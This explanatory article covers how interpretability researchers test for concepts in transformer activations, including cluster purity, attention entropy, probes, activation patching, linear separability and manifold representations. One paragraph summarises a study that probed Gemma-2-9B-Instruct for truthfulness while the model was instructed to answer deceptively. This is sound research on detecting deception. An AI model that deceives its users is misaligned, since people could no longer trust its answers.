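# Concept clusters in transformer activations: what cluster purity and attention entropy show

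## Hidden states, attention weights and what counts as a concept

Almost all current large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer turns text into lists of numbers, changes those lists over many layers of arithmetic, and uses the result to predict the next word. The rules for these changes come from training, so the source code doesn't show whether a model distinguishes verbs from nouns, or praise from complaint. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, have to find this out by measurement.

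Researchers use two relatively simple measurements, cluster purity and attention entropy, to argue that a model holds distinct concepts. To measure cluster purity, an algorithm groups the model's activations, which are lists of numbers, by closeness, without access to their meaning. An analyst then checks how much of each group is one kind of thing. Attention entropy measures how widely a word draws on other words through attention, the mechanism that moves information between them. It is low when a word draws mostly on one or two others and high when it draws on many. The strength of the argument depends on some details of the transformer and on what "concept" means.

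### From words to a prediction

The sentences "They fished from the bank" and "They borrowed from the bank" differ only in the verb, which determines whether "bank" means a riverside or a company.

A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For simplicity, we treat each word here as one token. A lookup table gives each token a vector, an ordered list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. The table has only one entry for "bank". *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) points out that "bank" therefore starts from the same vector in "central bank" and "river bank", and that any later difference comes from the surrounding text.

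The layers bring that difference in. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe each layer as two additions to the vector $x_i$ at position $i$:

$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i + \text{Attention}(x_1,\dots,x_i), \qquad x_i^{\text{new}} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

The attention term brings in information from other positions. FFN stands for the feed-forward network, which works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a non-linear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. A token's vector after a given layer is its hidden state, or activation, at that layer. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's hidden state by one more matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities.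 For example, "of" might be a likely continuation of "They fished from the bank", and "to" a likely continuation of "They borrowed from the bank".

In GPT-type models, the hidden state at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. The hidden state at "bank" can depend on an earlier word such as "fished", but in "the bank of the river" it cannot depend on "river". In BERT, the 2018 Google model used in much of the early clustering work, the hidden state at "bank" depends on the words on both sides.

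### Attention weights and value vectors

The attention term is a sum over several attention heads, which work in parallel; BERT-base has twelve in each of its twelve layers. Every head has its own learned matrices, and with them it computes three vectors for each position: a query, a key and a value. The rule for combining them goes back to *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer. For position $i$ and an earlier position $j$ (or $i$ itself), the head takes the dot product of query and key, divides by the square root of the key's dimension $d_k$, and applies the softmax function:

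$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

The attention weights $a_{ij}$ lie between 0 and 1, and for any one position they sum to 1. Suppose that at "bank" the scaled scores for "They", "fished", "from", "the" and "bank" are 1, 3, 0, 0 and 1. Their exponentials are 2.72, 20.09, 1, 1 and 2.72, which sum to 27.52. Dividing each exponential by this total gives weights of 0.099, 0.730, 0.036, 0.036 and 0.099. Attention entropy summarizes how spread out these weights are in one number. It is fairly low here because "fished" has almost three quarters of the total weight, and it would be highest if all five tokens had a weight of 0.2.

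The attention output depends on the value vectors as well as the weights. Each weight multiplies a value vector, and value vectors differ in length. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) gives an example in which a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 contributes 2.0, twice as much as the full weight of 1.0 on a vector of length 1.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured how much this matters. They ran 992 Wikipedia passages through BERT-base and compared each weight with the length of the vector it multiplies, taken after the head's output matrix is applied. The separator token that BERT's input format places after each passage received very large weights but added little, because its vector tended to be short where its weight was high (a rank correlation of −0.69). For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06,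 so although vector lengths typically varied by about 22% around a head's average, they did not systematically cancel the weights. The weights are therefore a tolerable rough guide for most words but a bad one for a few very common tokens, and attention tends to concentrate on those tokens. A position that receives much attention while the head copies little from it is called an attention sink. A head that concentrates its attention on a sink will have low entropy whatever it contributes to the sentence.

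### What "concept" has meant

A concept is most often a label that the analyst supplies, such as a part of speech, a tense, a sentiment or a dictionary sense of "bank". The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) lists studies that took such labels from Wikipedia categories, classification datasets and human annotators. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) defines a concept more formally as a discrete variable with human-interpretable values, and treats text as the product of a process that depends on many such variables. Under this definition, concepts belong to the process that produces the text, and it remains an open question whether anything in the model corresponds to them.

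Labels of this kind depend on choices about word senses. *Does BERT Make Any Sense?* (2019) plotted BERT's vectors for "bank" by their senses in WordNet, a lexical database of English. The senses include a bank building, sloping land, and a supply or stock, as in a developer's "land bank". In a sentence about a man who laughed all the way to the bank, "bank" is labelled as the building. A coarser dictionary or a stricter view of idioms would give the same vectors a different purity score.

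In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) clustered BERT's hidden states first and then asked annotators what the words in a cluster had in common. If the annotators found an answer, the cluster counted as a concept. Some of these clusters didn't follow the standard labels. For example, decimal numbers formed one cluster when they expressed percentages and another when they expressed sums of money, although a part-of-speech tagger marks them all as cardinal numbers. In the last layer, 30% of the 1,000 clusters matched a part-of-speech tag, meaning that at least 90% of the tokens in the cluster carried that tag. The figure rose to 50% with nine coarse tags instead of the usual fine ones. This method is good for discovering distinctions that nobody thought to look for, but it can't test whether the vectors cluster by concept, because the concepts are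 derived from the clusters.

A stricter usage treats a concept as a variable the model computes with. For example, an algorithm might work out the sense $S$ of "bank" from the earlier words, then choose the next word given $S$. The method in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) searches the network for a component that plays the role of $S$, which may be a direction spread over many neurons. To test a candidate, one runs both sentences, copies only that component of the hidden state from the "borrowed" run into the "fished" run, and compares the network's output with what the algorithm would give if $S$ had changed. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) uses a graded score called interchange intervention accuracy, the share of these tests in which the network and the algorithm agree.

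Cluster purity is measured against external labels, so it depends on the analyst's notion of a concept. Even with those labels, "the model has the concept of a riverbank" is too vague to test. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that a related claim, that models encode concepts as directions in activation space, is well defined only relative to a particular model, a location in it, a definition of the feature and a dataset. Claims about concept clusters need the same details.

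### Present, grouped, used

Suppose we have settled on labels that mark each "bank" as either a river edge or a company. We might then claim that the hidden states contain this information, that they cluster by it, or that the model uses the clustering. These are different claims, and many of the problems in the literature come from treating evidence for one as evidence for another.

A hidden state $R$ contains information about the sense $z$ if knowing the state reduces uncertainty about the sense. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) expresses this as mutual information, which can be written as $I(R,z) = H(z) - H(z \mid R)$, where $H$ is entropy. If half the sentences concern rivers and half companies, $H(z)$ is 1 bit, and a hidden state that fully determines the sense carries 1 bit of information about it. Researchers usually test for such information with a probe.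 As *Probing Classifiers* (2021) explains, they train a separate classifier to predict known labels from hidden states, and good performance counts as evidence that the states contain the information.

That is a low bar, because the words "fished" and "borrowed" already carry the same bit before any model has processed them. A probe may also succeed by memorising which words go with which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the control tasks that researchers introduced for this reason, which give word types random labels and measure how well the probe does on them.

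Hidden states are grouped by sense if those with the same sense lie closer to one another than to the rest. This is a stronger condition than a probe being able to read the sense, as a toy case with two numbers per vector shows. Suppose the second number is 1 for rivers and −1 for companies, and the first is 10 or −10 depending on something irrelevant, such as sentence length. The possible vectors are then (10, 1), (−10, 1), (10, −1) and (−10, −1). A probe that reads the second number is always right. But the two river vectors are 20 apart, while each is only 2 from a company vector, so any sensible clustering into two groups will split by sentence length. Each group will be half river and half company, which would show up as a cluster purity of 50% but not in the probe's accuracy.

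Studies of real word senses also suggest that vectors need not cluster by sense, even when the sense can often be read from them. *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (2019) averaged BERT's vectors for each labelled sense of a word and assigned new occurrences to the nearest average. This reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 71.1, against 64.8 for always guessing the most frequent sense. Results are worse without labels. *In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved* (Mosolova, Candito and Ramisch, 2026) compared unsupervised ways of grouping a word's occurrences by sense, and none beat putting them all into one cluster. The test set keeps the proportions of ordinary text, where many words have a single sense, and this favours the single-cluster approach considerably.

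A model uses an internal state when its output depends on that state. Yetman proposes that a state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman offers these conditions as jointly sufficient and leaves open whether they are necessary. None of them requires vectors to be close together, so on this account a model could represent the two senses of "bank" without forming two clusters.

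The opposite also occurs, when a network contains information that it does not use. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered the tense of new sentences with 78 to 83% accuracy, where chance is 50%, about as well as from networks trained on mixed tenses. When the networks started from random word vectors instead of pretrained ones, accuracy fell to between 60 and 63%, so much of the tense information came from the pretrained vectors. These networks used designs older than the transformer, but whatever the design, a probe's success in reading information does not show that the task required it.

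Testing whether a model uses the information in an activation requires changing the activation and measuring the effect on the output. Ablation replaces a component's output with zeros or with its average over a dataset. Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another. For example, a researcher could copy a hidden state from "They borrowed from the bank" into "They fished from the bank" and check whether "to" becomes more likely than "of" as the next word. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer patching as the more targeted method, because zeroing a vector removes all the information it carries, while patching changes only what differs between the two prompts. A positive patching result is therefore evidence only about that difference in those prompts.

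A rougher intervention is to amplify a component. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) cite Anthropic researchers' discovery of a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. The feature clearly affects the model's output, but because this setting never occurs in ordinary operation, the result is weak evidence of how much the model normally relies on the feature.

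*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the features a probe reads can differ from those a model uses. The experiment examined a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google model instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. The researchers split the model's hidden state into thousands of features with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network built for that purpose. Of the 100 features most aligned with the probe, only 12 were among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Ablating features on both lists flipped 13 to 27% of answers, depending on how many were removed, compared with 6% for features only on the probe's list and 1% for random features. On held-out statements, the gap between shared and probe-only features narrowed to 12% against 8.5%, so the probe-only features did have some effect.

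The most direct study of "bank" itself is *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026). In GPT-2 Small, the average cosine distance (a measure of the angle) between a word's hidden states in two contexts rose from 0.07 in early layers to 0.22 in middle layers, then fell to 0.17 in late layers. The next-token predictions read off at each layer kept diverging. When the researchers patched late hidden states from one context into the other, about 95% of the ten most likely next tokens matched the context the patch came from, both in this model and in two larger ones. They conclude that the models keep using the distinction between senses even as it becomes harder to see in the geometry.

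The patching result is less striking than it sounds, because a hidden state patched into the last few layers goes through almost no further processing before it becomes the prediction, so the prediction is almost bound to follow it. The example sentences are also a problem. One pair compares "The bank of the river was muddy" with "I need to go to the bank to deposit money", but all three models process text only forwards. At "bank" in the first sentence, the model has seen only "The", so the distance between the two hidden states reflects the different openings and can't reflect the later mention of a river. The results still support a narrower finding, that two hidden states can become closer in angle while the predictions computed from them move further apart.

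## What it means for concepts to be separable

Researchers who report that a model separates two concepts may mean any of several arrangements of its hidden states, some of which produce a low purity score. Suppose again that each hidden state at "bank" has a label, river or company. The two sets are linearly separable if a flat boundary has every river vector on one side and every company vector on the other. In symbols, there is a vector $w$ and a number $b$ such that $w \cdot x > b$ for every river vector $x$ and $w \cdot x < b$ for every company vector $x$. The two sets form clusters with gaps if vectors with the same sense lie close together and the space between the senses is mostly empty.

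A concept can also be a direction, a fixed vector that the model adds to a hidden state whenever the concept applies, along with other vectors for tense, topic and so on. Concepts with a natural order, such as the days of the week, may lie along a curve or a curved surface (a manifold).

### A boundary without clusters

The earlier toy case, with four vectors for "bank", showed that clustering can miss a label that a probe recovers easily. A larger example shows how stretched the data must be for this to happen. It has 1,000 vectors with two coordinates, $x$ and $y$, split into two classes of 500. The $y$ coordinate averages −1 in one class and +1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both. The $x$ coordinate is unrelated to the class and averages 0 with a standard deviation of 10, so each class forms a long, thin horizontal strip. The line $y = 0$ separates the strips almost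 perfectly, because a vector would have to be five standard deviations from its class's average $y$ to cross it. If the coordinates are normally distributed, that happens about once in 3.5 million draws.

The clustering algorithm k-means, with two clusters, looks for the split that minimizes the average squared distance between each vector and the mean of its cluster. A split by class leaves all the variance along $x$, which is $10^2 = 100$, plus $0.2^2 = 0.04$ along $y$, for a total of 100.04. A cut at $x = 0$ reduces the variance along $x$ to $100(1 - 2/\pi) \approx 36.3$ and leaves 1.04 along $y$, for a total of about 37.4. So k-means cuts across the strips, and each cluster contains roughly equal numbers from both classes. The purity is about 0.51, slightly above 0.5 because purity counts whichever class happens to be larger in each cluster.

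The split by class would score better only if the standard deviation along $x$ were below about 1.25. Dividing each coordinate by its own standard deviation would also fix this example but wouldn't help if the strips ran diagonally. An algorithm that follows chains of close neighbours might recover the strips in either case.

Concepts in trained models may also lie along directions of low variance. In *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) took 27 concepts, such as male versus female or a verb versus its past tense, and computed a direction for each from the average difference between the hidden states of paired words. They then ranked directions in the hidden-state space by how much the rows of the model's output matrix, which turns hidden states into token scores, vary along them. Averaged over 17 models, the top directions had to include 92.6% of this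 variance to capture half of a concept vector's squared length, compared with 75.8% for a random vector. Although the concepts thus lay mostly in directions of low variance, linear probes on two of the models identified them with over 99% accuracy.

Subtracting paired words cancels whatever they have in common, which could produce this pattern by itself. But the pattern also appeared in directions from sparse autoencoders, which involve no subtraction. The parallel with the strips is still loose, because the variance is that of the output matrix, not of the hidden states an analyst would cluster.

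### Why a boundary is easy to find

In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover counted how many labellings of a set of points a flat boundary can reproduce. Take $p$ points in $N$ dimensions in general position, which means roughly that they have no accidental alignments. There are $2^p$ ways to give each point one of two labels. The number that a boundary through the origin can separate is

$$C(p,N) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\binom{p-1}{k}$$

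If $p$ points in $N$ dimensions are linearly independent, which requires $p \le N$, a linear boundary through the origin exists for each of their $2^p$ possible labellings, including a random one. With the labels coded as $y_i = \pm 1$, a vector $w$ gives such a boundary if $w \cdot x_i = y_i$ for every point. These are $p$ linear equations in $N$ unknowns, and linear independence guarantees a solution. A boundary that need not pass through the origin has one more unknown, so it can handle one more point.

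With more points than dimensions, separability remains cheap for a while and then quickly becomes rare. *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, a New York University note, gives an approximation for large samples:

$$\text{separable share} \approx \Phi\left(\frac{2N-p}{\sqrt{p}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a draw from a standard normal distribution falls below $z$. In 1,000 dimensions, about 99% of all labellings of 1,900 points are separable, compared with half for 2,000 points and 1.5% for 2,100.

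Hidden states often have thousands of dimensions, and many labelled datasets have fewer examples than that. Cover's theorem implies that a linear classifier can usually fit such a dataset without error, whatever the labels are. *RAPTOR* (2026) reports tests of linear classifiers on small training sets from six datasets, including ones on sarcasm and hate speech, at each of 28 layers. The classifier fit the training set without error in 152 of the 168 cases. Sarcasm was separable at all 28 layers, but given Cover's theorem, this is only weak evidence that the first layer already represents sarcasm.

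A better test uses examples that were not used to fit the boundary. A boundary fitted to random labels will do no better than chance on new examples, so high accuracy there is evidence of a real regularity. Another measure, manifold capacity, treats each class as a cloud of points. It is the largest number of clouds per dimension that a flat boundary could still sort under random labels. For single points the capacity is 2, by Cover's theorem, and it falls as the clouds grow. In *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), capacity and probe accuracy both peaked when a model computed the result of a logical expression. Afterwards accuracy fell much more slowly than capacity, so a probe could still read the result after the clouds had become harder to separate.

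In *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) looked for separability in 11 language models and six scientific topics. They found that information about meaning consistently lies in low-dimensional subspaces, where the different domains are linearly separable, and that the separation becomes clearer in deeper layers. An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models Encode Semantics in Low-Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, gives 12 layers per model.

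The low dimension is the most important part of this finding because of Cover's theorem. In a full hidden state of 4,096 dimensions, for example, any two sets of texts would normally be separable if they totalled 4,096 texts or fewer, whatever they were about. In a subspace of 10 dimensions, a boundary through the origin can reproduce only about 3 in $10^{18}$ of the possible two-class labellings of 100 texts. Separability there would be strong evidence of a real difference, if the researchers chose the subspace without using the labels. But it would be evidence that the hidden states encode the topic, not that they cluster by it. Texts about different sciences also use different words, so the difference may already be present in the input.

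Saglam and colleagues also found clearer separation under prompts that call for structured reasoning or safe behaviour, even when the surface content was the same. Topic vocabulary is less likely to explain this result. But the prompts still differ, so the hidden states may reflect the wording of the instructions without any change in how the model reasons. The researchers also trained a small network on final-layer hidden states to detect malicious requests, which substantially raised refusal rates. That network is non-linear, so its success doesn't depend on the separability being linear.

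### Directions that can be active together

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models represent high-level concepts as directions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis in Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch) formalizes this idea, and *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) restates the definition for a yes-or-no attribute. A direction represents the attribute if adding any positive multiple of it to a hidden state makes the attribute more probable and leaves the probabilities of causally unrelated attributes unchanged. The definition does not require hidden states with the attribute to be near one another.

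Sentiment is a standard example. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* reports that a single direction captures most of it across a range of tasks, with positive text at one end and negative text at the other. Text can also be mildly positive or neutral, so there is no reason to expect a gap in the middle.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, split the hypothesis as researchers have usually understood it into two claims: that every concept has a one-dimensional direction, and that a hidden state is a sum of a few such directions out of a very large number. The second claim amounts to

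$$x = \sum_i f_i v_i$$

where $v_i$ is the direction of concept $i$ and $f_i$ is its strength in this hidden state, which is zero for most concepts most of the time. In 1,000 dimensions only 1,000 directions can be perpendicular to one another, and text involves many more concepts than that. Superposition is the proposal that models get around this limit by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular.

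Three concepts can sometimes be separated in two dimensions. If their directions have length 1 and are 120 degrees apart, the dot product of any two is −0.5. When only the first concept is active, with strength 1, the dot products of the hidden state with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so a threshold at zero identifies the active concept. When the first two are active, the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and the threshold still works. But when all three are active, the vectors cancel and the hidden state is the same as when none is active. The scheme therefore relies on few concepts being active at once. Interference is much smaller in high dimensions, where two random directions typically have a dot product of about 0.016 in size if there are 4,096 dimensions.

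Concepts that can be active together are a problem for clustering algorithms, which usually put each hidden state in only one group. Suppose verb tokens vary in three independent ways: past or present, positive or negative, and formal or informal. If each property has its own direction, perpendicular to the others, the hidden states lie at the eight corners of a box. With two clusters, k-means splits the box across its longest side. If that side is tense, the purity is 1 for tense and 0.5 for the other two properties, although the model represents all three equally cleanly. With eight clusters, every property would have a purity of 1, but 20 such properties would have over a million combinations, and most clustering experiments have fewer tokens than that. A low purity for sentiment may therefore mean only that the vectors for other concepts are longer.

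*Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* gives some evidence of such overlap in large models. The paper averages hidden states from DeepSeek-V3 over sentences with the same grammatical structure, and separately over sentences with the same meaning. Subtracting the structural average from a sentence's vector strongly changed its similarity to sentences with matching structure, and subtracting the meaning average did the same for sentences with matching meaning. A sentence's vector can therefore belong to one group by structure and a different group by meaning.

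Xiong extends this to explain how categories overlap. Each attribute, such as "can fly" or "can hunt", has a direction and a threshold, and a category is the region where all its attributes exceed their thresholds. An eagle lies in the regions for both birds and predators, whereas in a partition it could belong to only one category. Xiong tested this on animals, plants, food, events and cognition in WordNet. GPT-4o supplied the attributes of each object, so the labels reflect a language model's judgement. Xiong uses graded thresholds because perfect separation is rare in practice.

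### Circles and other manifolds

Engels and colleagues dispute the claim that every concept is represented by a single direction. In GPT-2 they found planes in which the hidden states for the days of the week form a circle, in order from Monday to Sunday, and similar circles for months and for the years of the twentieth century. These representations are still linear in the sense that each lies in a flat subspace of more than one dimension.

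A circle is interesting only if it can't be split into two simpler concepts. Four equally spaced points on a circle can be split, because rotating them by 45 degrees gives the corners of an upright square, which two independent yes-or-no concepts would also produce. No rotation splits seven equally spaced points this way. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift turns it into statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. They use two indices to measure how far a two-dimensional feature $f$ is from each case.

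The separability index is $S(f) = \min I(a;b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the coordinates after a rotation, $I$ is their mutual information, and the minimum is over all rotations. It is zero if some rotation makes the coordinates independent. ("Separable" here means statistically independent and has nothing to do with a boundary between classes.) The mixture index is the largest fraction of points that fit into a thin band around a straight line:

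$$M_\epsilon(f) = \max_{v,c} \Pr\left(|v\cdot f + c| < \epsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(v\cdot f + c)^2]}\right)$$

The researchers used $\epsilon = 0.1$. If only one of two concepts is active at a time, the points form a cross. The cross has a high mixture index because a band along one arm contains many of the points. Points that form a good circle score high on separability and low on mixture.

To find candidates, the researchers grouped the directions in a sparse autoencoder by the angles between them, which gave 1,000 groups for GPT-2. They rebuilt the hidden states from one group at a time and ranked the groups by $S(f)$ times $1 - M_\epsilon(f)$, using averages over several planes. Days ranked 9th, years 15th and months 28th. The researchers had already spotted these circles by eye, so the ranks are mainly a check on the indices. When they combined the two indices differently, months fell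 to 105th. They could not explain why they found so few other interpretable examples.

Purity does not measure the order of the days around the weekday circle. The hidden states mostly gather at seven points, so an algorithm that found those seven groups would get a purity near 1, even if the days were in a random order. The order does seem to carry meaning, because in Mistral 7B "very early on Monday" lies closer to Sunday than "very late on Monday" does. Linear separability on the circle depends on which days are grouped together. A straight line in the plane can separate the weekend from the other days, because Saturday and Sunday are neighbours, but no line can separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other four days.

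A model that represents the days of the week as a circle may not be able to use that circle. GPT-2 correctly answered only 8 of 49 questions such as "What day comes two days after Monday?", about as many as it would get by guessing. Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29, and intervening on the circle changed both models' answers.

Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Concepts*, searched for manifolds without choosing the concepts in advance. For each of nine models and model versions, they took 100,000 token positions from 5,000 sentences, compressed the hidden states to 50 dimensions, and ran an algorithm that groups tokens in dense regions and leaves the rest unassigned. The median share of tokens assigned to a group was 0.45, and the share fell from about 0.65 in early layers to 0.4 in later ones. The median score for separation between dense regions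 was 0.27 on a scale from −1 to 1, and it tended to fall along with the share of grouped tokens. The compression method preserves near neighbours better than distances, so the size of any gaps is uncertain.

### Regions around landmarks

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose in *Into the Rabbit Hull* that concepts in vision transformers, which process patches of an image instead of words, are regions. They began with the linear picture and extracted 32,000 concept directions from DINOv2, a vision model from Meta. The directions were farther from perpendicular than the linear picture predicts, and those relevant to one task, such as finding the edges of objects, tended to lie in a small subspace.

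Their alternative, the Minkowski representation hypothesis, starts from how attention works. A head's attention weights are never negative and sum to 1, so its output is a weighted average of value vectors and lies in their convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains them all. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so the result lies in the Minkowski sum of these regions, which is the set of all points you can get by adding one point from each. For example, the Minkowski sum of a horizontal and a vertical line segment is a rectangle.

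On this view, a patch showing a rabbit might combine positions near "rabbit" among animals, "brown" among colours and "fluffy" among textures. Each concept is closeness to a landmark. Movement towards "rabbit" ends at that landmark, whereas one could move along a direction indefinitely.

Fel and colleagues offer this as a working hypothesis, with some early evidence. Mixtures of about ten landmarks per image reconstructed the hidden states at least as well as a sparse autoencoder. Straight lines between two hidden states left the region where real hidden states lie, while paths through near neighbours stayed close to it. The argument about attention covers only the attention output, but the hidden state also includes the previous layer's vector and the feed-forward network's contribution.

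Even if the hypothesis is right, the regions may be impossible to recover from the hidden states of one layer. A regular hexagon, for example, is the Minkowski sum of three line segments and also of two triangles. An analyst who saw only the hexagon couldn't tell whether the model combined three concepts that each vary between two extremes or two concepts with three landmarks each. Fel and colleagues prove that this ambiguity is general, and suggest using attention weights and the outputs of individual heads to resolve it.

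### When classes do become tight clusters

Neural collapse, which Papyan and colleagues described in image classifiers in 2020, is a well-known case in which concepts become clusters in the strongest sense. If training continues after a classifier labels every training image correctly, the last-layer vectors of each class shrink towards their average, and the class averages move to equal distances from one another. With three classes, the averages are 120 degrees apart around their common centre. With $K$ classes, the cosine of the angle between any two is $-1/(K-1)$, or about −0.11 for ten classes. Any reasonable clustering algorithm given the right number of clusters then achieves a purity of 1.

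In neural collapse, the groups are the training labels. A language model's training label is the next token, but the concepts that analysts test, such as sentiment or part of speech, usually aren't labels. Full collapse by token is also geometrically impossible in many models, because at most $N+1$ points in $N$ dimensions can all be equally far apart. GPT-2 Small has 768 dimensions, so it has room for 769 equidistant averages, but its vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens.

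In *Capsule Lens*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026) compared vision and language models with one measure of how much concepts overlap. They fitted a region called a capsule to 50 examples of each concept. A capsule is a cone around the examples' average direction, wide enough to include the example furthest from it in angle, and cut off at the examples' shortest and longest vector lengths. They then measured the share of new examples of the concept inside the capsule, $\rho^+$, and the share of non-examples inside it, $\rho^-$. Their disentanglement score is $\rho^+/(\rho^+ + \rho^-)$, which is 0.5 if the two shares are equal and 1 if the capsule contains no non-examples.

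Across models, about 94% of new examples fell inside their concept's capsule. But for 1,000 visual concepts such as "stripes", average disentanglement was only 0.50 to 0.55, depending on the part of the model. If a concept has a score of 0.55 and typical coverage, its capsule also contains about three quarters of the non-examples. In the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, average disentanglement was 0.79 for concepts defined by particular words and 0.57 for concepts based on human labels of word meaning.

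The trend across layers differed between the two kinds of model. In several vision encoders, disentanglement rose markedly towards the last layers, which Tang and colleagues describe as consistent with phenomena such as neural collapse. When they trained CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, from scratch, the cones in the final block narrowed from a cosine distance of about 0.61 to 0.28, while those in earlier blocks widened. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, by contrast, concepts generally became more entangled in later layers, especially those defined by particular words.

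The visual scores are low because the labelled object covers a median of 30% of its image, so a vector for the whole image also has to represent much else. Overlapping capsules don't rule out a separating boundary, since a single unusual example can widen a cone. A concept can also form more than one cluster. At layer 12 of a CLIP model, the examples of "stripes" formed two groups at different angles from their average direction.

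*Capsule Lens* found a decline in separation in the language model, while Saglam and colleagues found clearer separation in deeper layers. The apparent conflict reflects a difference in what they measured. Saglam and colleagues tested for a flat boundary between scientific domains, whereas the strongest decline in *Capsule Lens* concerns how much the regions for individual words overlap. A passage about physics remains about physics as the model processes it, and its topic helps to predict what comes next. The identity of the current word matters less in the later layers, where the hidden state is increasingly used to predict the next word.

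## How activations are clustered and what has been found

Researchers choose the texts, the layer, the vectors, the clustering algorithm and the number of clusters, and each choice can affect whether a model's hidden states appear to cluster by concept.

### From text to vectors

Dalvi and colleagues studied BERT using an approach that many later studies adopted. They started with 250,000 news sentences containing about 5 million tokens. Their clustering algorithm could handle only about 200,000 vectors, so they dropped function words such as "the" and "of", words that occurred only once, and words that occurred more than ten times. Their clusters therefore leave out the most common words in English.

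Filtering words by frequency affects the results. In *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models*, Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2024) clustered hidden states from Meta's 2023 language model Llama-2-7B, with and without words that occurred fewer than 5 or more than 1,000 times. Removing these words halved the data, and the share of part-of-speech tags with at least one matching cluster fell from 56% to 29%. Part of this drop is unavoidable, because some tags, such as the one for determiners, consist almost entirely of very common words.

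Most studies cluster each layer separately. If a study reports only its best layer, that score is the highest of a dozen or more attempts and may be partly due to luck.

Researchers must next choose which vector represents a word or a text. Models often split a rare word into several tokens. Dalvi and colleagues averaged the hidden states of these tokens, whereas Liu and Wu (2026) used only the first token's hidden state in *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT*. For a whole sentence, researchers often use the hidden state of CLS, a special token at the start of BERT's input. In GPT-type models, they tend to use the last token because only its hidden state can depend on the entire text.

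Researchers may then normalise the vectors. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation stops a few highly variable coordinates from dominating the distances. Subtracting the average vector leaves straight-line distances unchanged but can greatly change the angles between vectors. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) point in almost the same direction, with a cosine of 0.98. If the dataset's average is (10, 0), subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions and have a cosine of −1.

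Clustering takes less computation with fewer dimensions, but reducing them can discard the concept being studied. Principal component analysis, a common method, keeps the directions in which the data vary most, so it would discard the coordinate that separates the two long strips in the earlier example. Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*, avoided it for fear of losing information. Wu and Varshney (2025), in *Transformer-based Causal Language Models Perform Clustering*, applied t-SNE when it improved the clustering scores, which biases those scores upwards. This method is designed to keep near neighbours together on a flat map and can exaggerate the gaps between groups.

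### Ward's method and k-means

Most of the studies below use k-means or Ward's method. Both are designed to keep the total squared distance between the vectors and their cluster means small, but they search for clusters differently.

Ward's method is agglomerative, meaning that it builds clusters by merging. It starts with every vector in a cluster of its own and repeatedly merges the two clusters that add least to the total. For clusters $A$ and $B$ with $n_A$ and $n_B$ members and means $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$, the cost of merging is

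$$\Delta(A,B) = \frac{n_A n_B}{n_A+n_B}\,\lVert \mu_A-\mu_B\rVert^2$$

The algorithm stops when it reaches the number of clusters that the researcher asked for.

K-means starts with a chosen number of points as provisional means. It assigns each vector to the nearest mean, recalculates each mean from the vectors assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing.

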